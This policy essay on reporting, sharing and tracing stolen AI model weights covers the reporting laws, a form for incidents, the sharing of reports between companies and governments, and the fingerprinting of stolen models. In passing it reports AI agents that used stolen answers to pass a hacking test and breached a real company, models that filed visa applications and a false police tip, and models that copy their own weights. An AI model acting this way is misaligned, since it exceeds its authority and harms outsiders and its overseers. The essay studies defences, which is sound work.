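This incident is a good test of the laws because it was serious but injured nobody, although it wasn't a known theft of a model's weights. The three state-law categories that require harm don't apply. Arnold and Llerena find the deception category arguable at every step. The models used stolen answers to complete their developer's test, which may count as deceiving OpenAI, or they may have just used every means available. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, and apparently not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, since almost any gain in a model's abilities raises risk a little. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI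 may have had no duty under state law to report the breach.

An earlier report might have prevented some of the damage. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. The alert would not have started the reporting period under New York's rule, because nobody had determined that an incident had occurred. It might have done so under a "reasonable belief" rule that also covered near-misses, and a 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 30 June, 16 days before Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI wrote, with hindsight, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

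The result was different in Europe, where OpenAI told the European AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's duties generally apply to models that a company has put on the EU market, so it is less clear that they cover an incident involving only an unreleased model. A quiet theft may also cause none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The code of practice explicitly covers theft, but only for companies that signed it, and Meta declined to do so in 2025.

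### What the White House required in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had formed in late September, told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

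The cause was a set of accidents rather than a theft. Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's live website. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers.

The words "incidents involving their models" are broad enough to include theft. But the statement doesn't define "incident" or "immediately", or name an office to receive reports. Curi and colleagues note that it is also unclear what would happen to a company that failed to report. The statement cites no statute, so a company that kept quiet about a theft would probably have a good defence in court, though it might face political pressure in Washington.

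Within days, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies then published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, one of which is to notify the government.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is information or a computer system. An outsider who steals weights causes a cybersecurity incident, while a model that copies its own weights without instruction causes a control incident and possibly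 a cybersecurity incident too. A reporting rule that covered only control incidents would therefore miss theft by outsiders. The document tells developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights.

The administration also has a wider framework for overseeing advanced models but had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models, and that the companies consulted on it were essentially relying on memory.

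### How much suspicion is enough

Requiring developers to report thefts that have caused no harm leaves open how sure they must be that a theft occurred. The first evidence will usually be an odd log entry, and most odd entries have innocent explanations.

Suppose a developer's staff investigate a year's alerts and can't explain 12 of them. They give ten of these a 10% chance each of being a real theft and the other two a 50% chance each. If the estimates are right, the 12 alerts include two real thefts on average.

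| Report when the chance is at least | Reports | Real thefts reported | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The lower threshold catches twice as many thefts but produces nine more false alarms. If ten developers were like this one, the recipient would get 120 reports a year, about half the number that states sent to the nuclear database in 2025. A small office could read them all. The example's numbers are invented, but false alarms do seem much less of a concern when only a few companies train the models that matter. They would be a bigger concern if the rule covered every company with a copy of any model, so the lower threshold should apply only to models above some level of capability.

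A more serious objection is that companies may stop looking for incidents. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer with poor logs will find little to report, and a careful competitor that reports more will appear less secure. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments, where companies have an incentive to do the assessment badly if a finding creates a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

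A rule that developers must report theft therefore needs a second rule that they must check for it. Developers of covered models should have to record who reads the weights and how much data leaves the machines that hold them, and review those records at set intervals. Nuclear operators are required to count their stock as well as report losses, so they can't avoid reporting a loss by not counting.

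### Who reports, and to whom

The state laws put the duty to report on "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. But many other companies hold valuable weights. Fireworks AI, for example, runs and adapts models for others, so these laws probably wouldn't have required it to report its October breaches even if the breaches had led to an injury.

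When a radioactive source is lost, the licence holder must report it, even if another company made the source. The same rule would suit model weights. Whoever holds the copy that the thief accessed should report the incident and tell the developer at once, because the developer knows best what the model can do. The United States has not yet settled how to divide these responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users as future work.

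Outsiders should also be able to report, because the first person to notice a stolen model may be a researcher who sees it for sale. New York's reporting system will be open to the public, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and California's law has a similar provision.

The state agencies that receive reports under these laws are odd choices for investigating model theft, especially by foreign spies. California's office mainly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's department supervises banks and insurers. Arnold and Llerena argue that states will often lack the resources and expertise for national security matters, and that the federal government will take the lead.

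A single national point of contact, like the one each country names for the nuclear database, would be better. Anyone reporting an incident would send one form to that office, which would pass it on to other agencies under agreed rules. New York already allows for this. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says the state can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

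### Which clock to start

Hoefer distinguishes between when an incident happens, when the company detects it, and when the company tells someone. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a strict reporting deadline, because the deadline would have started at detection and most of the delay came before that.

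The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October. If the deadline had run from that date, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 9 October and a 15-day limit by 21 October, two days before the second intrusion began. But if it had run only from when Fireworks confirmed that models were involved, even a one-hour limit might not have required a report before November.

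A workable rule would require the holder to send a short notice of what it knows and doesn't know within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, and a fuller report within five days, the deadline in the EU code. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar sequence when rapid reporting would interfere with the response, with a simple notice first and a thorough account after the company has resolved the incident.

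The first notice would usually come too late to stop the transfer, but whoever receives the notice could still warn other companies that use the same software and prepare to act if the file appears.

### A form for stolen weights

New York will require incident reports to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet all four requirements without naming the model or saying whether a copy left the company.

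The form below adapts Part 1 of the nuclear database's incident notification form. Part 2 would cover the method of the break-in, the suspects and the progress of the investigation, and the reporter could restrict access to it, as states do now.

| Part 1 field | What to enter |
| --- | --- |
| Reporter | Developer, host, customer or outsider |
| Event | Theft, leak, suspected copying, access with no sign of copying, or a false offer |
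| Model and version | Name and size, and whether this version has had safety training |
| Time window | The earliest and latest times at which the copying could have happened |
| Amount transferred | Data sent out, next to the size of the whole file |
| Encryption | Whether the copied file was encrypted |
| Keys | Whether the intruder could have reached the decryption keys |
| Safeguards absent | Protections on the hosted service that the copy lacks |
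| Copies seen elsewhere | Places and dates, or "none known" |
| Confidence | The estimated chance that a usable copy got out |
| Group | I, II or III |

Which version of the model was stolen matters because developers keep internal copies that haven't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who takes one doesn't have to remove the safeguards.

The form has separate questions about encryption and keys because encryption makes a stolen file nearly useless unless the thief also has the keys. Replacing the keys after the theft protects the developer's other files, but the old keys still open the stolen one.

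The nuclear form includes a question about whether the authorities have the material back under control. For model weights, that question would invite a false "yes" as soon as the police seized one drive, so the form for weights has a question about copies seen elsewhere. "None" isn't an allowed answer, because nobody can know that no other copies exist.

The three groups carry over with small changes. Group I covers confirmed or likely intent to sell, pass on or misuse the weights. Group II covers unknown intent, and Group III covers accidents and other cases with no such intent, such as an engineer copying a model to a laptop to work at home. If an AI system took the weights, officials may be unable to establish its intent. They could classify the case by what the system did with the copy, and use Group II when they don't know what it did.

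Intent is a less reliable guide to danger for a leaked model than for a radioactive source. If an employee accidentally posts weights on a public website, the incident belongs in Group III, but it could give more people access to the model than a theft by a spy who keeps it secret. Recipients should read the group alongside the field for copies seen elsewhere.

### An invented theft and its update

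Corvane is a fictional developer whose newest model, Corvane 4, has 800 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is 1.6 terabytes. On Tuesday 2 March 2027, an engineer notices that a server sent 1.1 terabytes to a rented machine abroad on Saturday night. Nobody at the company recognises the destination. The company sends its first notice on Wednesday morning.

Seventeen days later, Corvane can add that an anonymous seller has offered the model to a security firm and provided sample answers, which Corvane has matched to its own copy. Investigators have also found that the intruder compressed the file before sending it.

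| Field | First notice, 3 March | Update, 20 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporter | Developer | No change |
| Event | Suspected copying | Theft |
| Model and version | Corvane 4, 800 billion weights, with safety training | No change |
| Time window | 27 February, 21:00 to midnight | 27 February, 21:10 to 23:40 |
| Amount transferred | 1.1 of 1.6 terabytes (69%) | Whole file, compressed to 1.1 terabytes |
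| Encryption | Unknown | Not encrypted when sent |
| Keys | Probably exposed | Exposed, replaced on 4 March |
| Safeguards absent | Request filters, account checks and usage logs | No change |
| Copies seen elsewhere | None known | One seller, number of buyers unknown |
| Confidence | 60% | 98% |
| Group | II | I |

On 3 March Corvane didn't know who was responsible or whether it had lost a usable copy. A rule that required proof would have let it wait until the seller appeared, more than two weeks after the thief got the file.

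The update should keep the original serial number and the first answers. Recipients can then see what changed, and analysts can later check how often incidents given a 60% chance of being real turned out to be real. If only a tenth of them did, recipients would know to discount developers' 60% estimates.

If the rented machine had turned out to belong to a contractor running a badly documented backup, Corvane would instead have moved the report to Group III. It should not delete the report, because other companies could learn from a near-miss in which nobody recognised a backup. Hoefer makes the same case for near-misses in general, arguing that a series of them can show what nearly fails repeatedly, rather than what failed once in an accident.

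### Penalties and protection

A candid report that helps a regulator understand what failed can also be used against the company in court. Hoefer points out that a record of when a company discovered a problem and what its engineers knew would be valuable to anyone suing or prosecuting it. Axios reported that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states asked it to preserve documents. The states may have had good reasons, but their response may make other companies less willing to disclose incidents.

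Fines for silence are low by comparison. California's go up to $1 million per violation. New York planned a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the limits in its original text, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Suppose admitting a theft would cost a company $20 million in legal fees and lost customers, and it sees a 10% chance that the authorities would uncover a theft it had hidden. Looking only at the money, it would stay silent unless the fine exceeded $200 million:

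$20 million ÷ 0.1 = $200 million

This leaves out the damage to the company's reputation if the concealment were discovered, which could be far larger than any fine. But a company that doesn't expect to be caught may give that damage little weight.

The White House has tried both approaches. In October the task force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. On 12 November its officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months because existing standards might be discouraging companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

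That offer may be too narrow to change many decisions about whether to report. It comes from federal officials, so it doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. A company that reports a theft in the eleventh month can't be sure that the protection will last until the investigation ends. The Justice Department also said in guidance issued on 3 December that federal law enforcement would "investigate and prosecute" AI misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

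A more reliable arrangement would bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the notification form as evidence against a company that filed it on time, and this protection would not expire. They could still obtain the underlying logs and question the engineers, so a negligent company could not escape liability by reporting. *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers* already exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but that exemption doesn't keep them out of court. A company that knowingly hid a theft or failed to keep the required logs would lose the protection and face a fine large enough to matter, perhaps a percentage of its revenue. Without a penalty for missing logs, the easiest defence would be to keep no records.

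## Sharing reports among companies and rival governments

After a developer reports a theft to its own government, someone has to decide who else should see the report. The IAEA can send its reports to 145 states because few of them want each other's missing material. A country with thousands of caesium gauges, for example, gains nothing from learning that its neighbour has lost one. But governments do want each other's best AI models, and the states most capable of stealing one are also those a worldwide register would most need as members.

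### What a report gives away

If the thief who robbed Corvane, the invented developer, worked for the intelligence service of a country in the register, that service would read Corvane's first notice four days after the theft. It would learn that Corvane had noticed the transfer, was only 60% sure a usable copy had got out, and had probably exposed its keys. The service could then abandon the rented machine before investigators reached it, and use the keys before Corvane replaced them. A second government, uninvolved in the theft, would learn that a copy of Corvane 4 now existed outside the company, perhaps with a holder who was easier to rob.

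Restricting Part 2 of the form, as states can do in the nuclear database, wouldn't prevent this, because all these details are in Part 1.

Unlike a hospital that loses a radioactive source, Corvane also has to worry that competitors might use news of the theft to win its customers. But if nobody else hears of the theft, the intruder can use the same method on another developer, and websites that host models won't know which file to look for.

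### What developers already share

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from advanced AI. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and examples of threat information are possible attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.

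A member could therefore warn the others how a thief got in. But the agreement's published categories don't mention stolen weights, and the agreement is voluntary, so a member can keep a theft to itself. Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, such as detecting intruders and planning for incidents, which should make competitors more willing to share information.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that get around safeguards, and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum calls the first year's results promising, but it doesn't seem to have published the number of warnings or an example of a warning that prevented an attack. It plans to invite other developers to take part.

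The Forum also warns that companies will share less if talking to each other can trigger a legal duty to report. It would have companies share near-misses and false alarms voluntarily. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they benefit from a narrow duty, but the worry is reasonable. Starting the reporting deadline when a company first reasonably suspects a leak avoids the problem, because warning a competitor would then never make the company's legal position worse.

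The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how an attacker might ask a model to explain its reasoning on difficult science problems, or how it would grade an answer, and then train another model on the replies. Honest users make the same requests, so a developer has trouble telling them from attackers. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, calls the effort a response to industrial espionage, but the copying that The Decoder describes doesn't involve taking model weights.

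The distillation work shows that fierce competitors will cooperate against a common opponent, but they may be less willing to cooperate over theft. Someone distilling models may use several companies' services at once, so each company sees only part of the traffic and gains from sharing information with the others. A theft usually has one victim, which gains little by telling its competitors and has more reason to be embarrassed.

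### What governments have agreed

Government institutes that test advanced AI have had an international network since 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It works on testing and doesn't appear to handle reports of theft.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is more useful. It requires the authorities to protect confidential information they receive under the Act, including trade secrets. But it lets the European Commission and member states share this information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if they have a confidentiality agreement with those countries. If a developer reported a theft to the European AI Office under the EU code of practice, the office could therefore pass the details to a regulator abroad, though Article 78 doesn't require it to.

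The newest arrangement is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories and notes that the list was still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

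The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and see value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies, among governments, and between the two. The theft of an advanced model would surely count as a serious cyber incident, although the text doesn't mention weights. But the signatories haven't set up an alert system, and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

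| Arrangement | Who takes part | Does it cover stolen weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six American companies | It covers attackers and their methods, but a member can stay silent about a loss |
| Distillation sharing | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | No |
| AI institute network | Government testing bodies | Apparently not |
| Article 78 | EU authorities and countries with a confidentiality agreement | It allows them to share a theft report |
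| Paris Call | At least six governments and nine companies | Probably, but there is no alert system yet |

No existing arrangement would reliably carry news of a theft from an American developer to a government outside the United States.

### Ortega's incident regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a national system. The proposal borrows its rules from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, three sectors where the worst accidents could kill thousands.

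Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, such as helping someone attack a power grid. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate containment where necessary. It could then use the model and the developer's documents to investigate the cause, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

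Each part has a precedent in American regulation. Nuclear plants have to report failures that could have affected safety, even if they didn't. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut reported that its secondary containment hadn't worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down. Laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is. Ortega's example of imposing lessons on a whole industry is the reinforced cockpit doors that the aviation regulator required after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

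Ortega doesn't discuss stolen weights, but this definition of an incident would identify the dangerous thefts fairly well, without a separate definition of them. A developer might argue that its model is safe because filters block dangerous requests. A thief's copy has no filters, so a theft weakens that argument and the developer must report it. No report is due if the developer argues instead that the model isn't capable of serious harm, because a theft doesn't weaken that argument.

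The scheme covers only released models, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write these cases earlier. It does not specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim, how hard developers must look for incidents, or who reports an incident involving an open-weight model. Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release.

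Containment is harder to adapt to theft because the developer cannot block a thief's access to stolen weights. In Ortega's worked example, by contrast, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. The developer blocks the attacker's access and reports the incident six hours after discovering it, and the agency warns the grid's operator.

The proposal doesn't cover sharing with other governments, but its last step, in which the agency orders all developers to close the same gap, is a good way to share lessons between competitors. The order tells developers what to fix without the agency having to say whose weights were stolen.

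### The stolen-weights scenario

Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which an American developer has built a very powerful model and plans to pause work on it until adequate safeguards are ready. Intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning to steal it. A foreign power then steals the weights, probably with help from an insider, and tries to use the model to build more powerful ones. It may lose control of these new models or use them to attack other countries.

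In the scenario, the intelligence agencies have the warning but only the developer can lock down its own machines, so the government has to pass the most valuable information to the company. A register that only collects reports from companies would not help. The two sides have held some workshops and roundtables but have no strong partnership. Any national agency that hosts a register should therefore have contacts at each developer who are cleared to receive secret warnings.

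Wasil and colleagues borrow from planning for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. They want an AI preparedness office like the White House's pandemic office, regular drills, a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency, and written plans with contact details for AI companies and computing providers. They worry that a junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who doesn't see why it matters. A register could have the same problem, since sending a report to 100 offices achieves little if nobody in them has the job of acting on it.

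Their proposals for preventing a theft include better security, diplomacy with the suspected attacker, disrupting its hacking operations in advance, and announcing that the United States would treat attempted theft of weights as a threat to national security. After a theft, the main response they mention is coordinating with everyone who holds the weights. They want countries to be able to tell each other quickly about AI emergencies, but don't say what such a message should contain or whether the suspected thief should receive it.

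Part of the study is also out of date. It relies on a 2023 executive order that required developers to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Choosing a host

An industry body, a national agency or an international secretariat could run the register.

| Host | Who reports | Who sees the report | How it could fail |
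| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry body | Its members | Other members | Victims stay silent, and companies outside it hear nothing |
| National agency | Anyone in the country who holds covered weights, and outsiders who find a copy | The agency and whoever it chooses to tell | The agency hoards reports or uses them against the company |
| International secretariat | Governments | All member states, at least in outline | The thief's government reads the reports, and others stop sending them |

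An industry body has the engineers who would understand a report fastest, but it can't compel anyone to send one. The Forum's membership is also too narrow. It has no European or Chinese members, and it doesn't include Fireworks AI, the company involved in the known case closest to a theft of weights.

A national agency can compel reports, protect the companies that send them and call in the police. It can also combine a company's logs with secret intelligence, which neither of the other hosts could do. But companies may not trust it. Anthropic was already in court with the US government when the Commerce Department restricted its models, and a company in that position might hesitate to report a weakness in its security. The agency may also have a conflict of interest, because the government's spies might want to keep using a software flaw instead of warning foreign developers about it.

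An international secretariat could reach countries whose governments barely speak to each other, but it would hear of a theft only after the company and the national agency. Reports of lost radioactive sources often reach the IAEA late, even though states have little to hide from each other about such losses.

The best arrangement would probably use all three bodies. The national agency would hold the full reports, and an industry body would pass technical warnings between developers. The secretariat would run little more than a noticeboard where national agencies could post what every member needs to know.

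*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director's June testimony to Congress, argues that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. The argument is convincing for the national and industry layers, since many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government as well as the Forum's agreement. It is less convincing for the international layer because neither the Forum nor the Paris Call includes China.

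China should be able to join the noticeboard. Chinese developers also have weights that could leak, and both governments have reason to keep a dangerous model away from criminals. Notices shouldn't name a suspected state, because an accused government might leave and its accuser would have to reveal evidence to support the charge. Governments can make accusations through diplomatic channels instead.

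Only national agencies should be able to post reports, and only after checking the evidence. Otherwise a developer could falsely claim that a competitor's model was a stolen copy of its own and get websites to remove it, and a government could do the same for a domestic company it favors.

### Antitrust, secrecy and the public

Companies may also withhold reports because they fear breaking competition law. Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law.

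Competition law mainly covers agreements between competitors on matters such as prices, output and whom to serve. A bare warning about a theft involves none of these. Companies risk breaking the law when they agree on a response, for example by all refusing to serve a suspected customer or by delaying their next models together. The warning should therefore contain only technical facts, and each company should decide alone how to respond. The distillation work is probably riskier, because the suspects are customers. Sending warnings through the national agency would reduce the risk further, because competitors would have less need to talk directly.

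Meserole also wants clarity on when sensitive information that companies volunteer to the government could become public. Without some protection, companies will volunteer less. But if every report stays secret indefinitely, the public can't tell whether companies are guarding dangerous models well or whether the agency acts on the reports it receives. The ITDB draws the same complaint, though it does at least publish yearly totals.

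Totals are less anonymous when there are few possible victims. The nuclear database's yearly total combines reports from dozens of states, so it reveals little about any one of them. If a register covers five developers and lists one theft, a rumour is enough to identify the victim. The total should therefore include companies that host or adapt other developers' models, and be published some months after the year ends. The agency should also publish an account of each confirmed theft after perhaps two years, unless an investigation still depends on the details. By then the model would have lost much of its value and the developer would have had time to fix the weakness.

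### Who should be told what

Before sending a detail to every member, the agency should assume that the thief will read it. If the detail would help the thief more than everyone else, the agency should send it only to people who can act on it.

This assumption is realistic. The nuclear database lets up to five people in each of 145 states log in, which makes 725. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a report to the thief, the chance that at least one of them would is about 52%:

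1 − 0.999^725 ≈ 0.52

For a list of 20 people the chance is about 2%.

| Audience | When | What they receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All member states, developers and major hosting sites | As soon as it would no longer help the thief | Advice on closing the weakness, without the victim's name. Once a copy is circulating, the name of the model and how to recognise it |
| The national agency, the developer, the company that held the copy, and any foreign agency or computing provider that can act | Within 24 hours | The parts of the full report that they need, such as how complete the copy is, where it went, whether the keys are safe and who is suspected |
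| The public | Yearly | Totals for thefts, suspected thefts and false alarms, and how many participants reported, had nothing to report or didn't reply |

If the intruder exploited a software flaw that has no fix yet, the software's maker should hear about it first, because other attackers would learn where to look from a general warning.

The agency should restrict the full report every time. If it restricted only some, a thief's government could infer from a restriction that the agency suspected a state.

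On 3 March, under this rule, the other developers would receive only advice to check for large weekend transfers to unfamiliar machines. Only a few people would know Corvane's name and the address of the rented machine, so that investigators might reach it before the thief knew they were looking. By 20 March the seller is advertising the model, so keeping the name secret no longer protects anyone, and every member would receive the name and a way to recognise the file. If the thief had been a spy who kept the copy hidden, the name would have stayed restricted, and the public would have seen only one more theft in the yearly total.

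## Identifying a stolen model and tracing it to its owner

After the notice about Corvane 4 goes out, anyone who comes across a suspicious model has to determine whether it is the stolen one. Police who find an unlabelled jar of uranium have a similar problem, and nuclear laboratories have spent decades working on it.

### How laboratories identify nuclear material

A sealed radioactive source usually has a serial number, so the easiest check is to look up that number. According to the IAEA's *Development of a National Nuclear Forensics Library*, a country with few radioactive materials may need little more than a list of serial numbers and labels.

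Uranium powder has no serial number, so laboratories identify it through nuclear forensics, working out its origin and history from its physical and chemical properties. They measure the proportions of its isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass), which depend on how far a plant enriched the uranium and whether it has been in a reactor. Impurities can indicate the type of ore or the chemical process used.

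They can also estimate when a plant last purified the uranium. Purification removes thorium, and afterwards uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, so the ratio between the two works as a clock. For material less than a few thousand years old:

age in years ≈ 354,000 × (thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms)

If there are 85 thorium-230 atoms for every million uranium-234 atoms, the uranium was last purified about 30 years ago. In an example from the IAEA, a country finds 30-year-old uranium fuel, but its only plant opened ten years ago, so the fuel can't have come from there. The method works only if the purification removed nearly all the thorium.

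Most of these measurements are of little use without something to compare them with. A national nuclear forensics library is a country's collection of records, experts and sometimes samples, covering the material it makes, uses or stores. Another country that finds unknown material can ask whether the material is consistent with that stock. The country with the library does the comparison itself, and can refuse to answer or answer without sharing its records. For example, researchers studying two americium sources sent a query to the US State Department, the contact for the American library.

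Attempts to trace nuclear material to its source are often inconclusive. The IAEA warns that even if every measurement matches a known source, the material may have come from elsewhere, since more than one plant may produce similar material. A mismatch can be more informative because it rules that source out.

Forensics can reveal a material's history without establishing who lost it, as a seizure in Bulgaria shows. In May 1999 customs officers searched a car at the Romanian border and found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a glass ampoule, inside a lead container lined with yellow wax. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California determined that the uranium had been in a reactor and that a plant had last purified it in about 1993. In 2001 French police seized a smaller amount in Paris, and its composition and packaging were so similar that the two samples probably came from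 the same source. Investigators suspected a plant in the former Soviet Union. But no government has publicly admitted losing the uranium, and it is still unclear who took it or how much more there is.

A stolen AI model should be easier to identify than stolen sensitive material, because the developer still has the original to compare with the suspected copy, though identifying the thief is no easier.

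### Exact copies

There are four main ways to match a suspect model to an original. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that calculating a fingerprint from a model's weights requires access to them, while testing its behaviour requires only being able to ask it questions.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | What a match shows | Does it survive further training? |
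| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File hash | The file | The files are identical | No |
| Weight fingerprint | The weights, or a sample of them | The models share ancestry | Usually, though very long training weakens it |
| Planted mark | Often only the answers | The suspect probably comes from a marked copy | Sometimes |
| Behaviour test | Only the answers | The models answer unusually alike | Usually, after ordinary fine-tuning |

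A hash is a short number calculated from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, two different files will practically never have the same hash, so a match almost certainly means the files are identical. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so a developer can give it to every hosting site.

Changing a single weight, or saving the model in another format, changes the hash completely, so hashes only identify unaltered copies of a leaked file. Those may be most of the copies people repost in the first few days, when identifying them is most useful. Large models are usually split into many files, and a register should list a hash for each one so that someone can recognise an incomplete copy.

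### Fingerprints in the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy resembles the original much more than an independently trained model does. A fingerprint measures this resemblance. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, describes one that can compare models of different sizes and designs.

To compare two models, Spanner combines each layer's weights into quantities that stay the same if someone rearranges the model's internals without changing its answers. It then expresses these quantities in terms of the tokens the models share, and calculates an angle between the two sets of layers. The angle is 0 for identical models and close to π/2, or about 1.57, for unrelated ones.

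Ritch tested Spanner on 117 models. These included 83 pairs in which one model was derived from the other's weights, and 2,625 pairs of unrelated models from different developers. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated pairs, Spanner detected 82 of the 83 related pairs (98.8%). The pair it missed included a small Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one and then training it extensively on larger models' outputs.

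Long further training also weakens the evidence. For nine pairs in which a developer had continued the original training on large amounts of new text, the median angle was 1.44, compared with 0.14 for ordinary fine-tuning. Unrelated models score so consistently near 1.57 that the difference is still detectable. But a thief with enough chips to retrain the model at length could make a match much less certain.

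*modelDNA* (2026), by Bin Adil and Aamir, is a lighter tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In its main test, it correctly identified the parents of all 13 related models and did not flag any of 107 unrelated pairs as related. The networking company Cisco released a similar kit in April 2026 that misclassified 4 of 111 pairs. All four errors involved drastic changes to a model's structure or vocabulary.

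Two unrelated models, StableLM and Pythia, use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that Cisco leaves tokenizers out of its score because such pairs would otherwise look related.

### Marks planted by the owner

An owner can also train a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then test a suspect model without seeing its weights.

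Further training can erase such marks. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) tested an early version on 11 models, and it worked 32% to 78% of the time after fine-tuning. *RAFP* (2025) found that two kinds of planted mark lost 10 to 35% of their detections after fine-tuning. Its own method searches for prompts that already produce distinctive answers, so the owner doesn't have to alter the model. The method recognised all the fine-tuned descendants of four base models.

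The advantage of a planted mark is that the owner can make an accidental match as unlikely as they like. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives the example of having a model memorise a random string of ones and zeros. An unrelated model would produce a particular string of 40 digits by chance about once in a trillion tries:

1 ÷ 2^40 ≈ 1 ÷ 1,100,000,000,000

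The same paper proposes a test that gives similar protection without a planted mark. A developer trains a model on examples in random order, and the finished model retains slight traces of that order. An independent model's answers should be unrelated to the order, so the developer can calculate how likely a match would be by chance. The developer has to keep the training records for this test, while a planted mark has to be in the weights before the theft.

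### When only the answers are visible

A thief can sell access to a stolen model without revealing the weights. Investigators may then only be able to ask the model questions and compare the answers.

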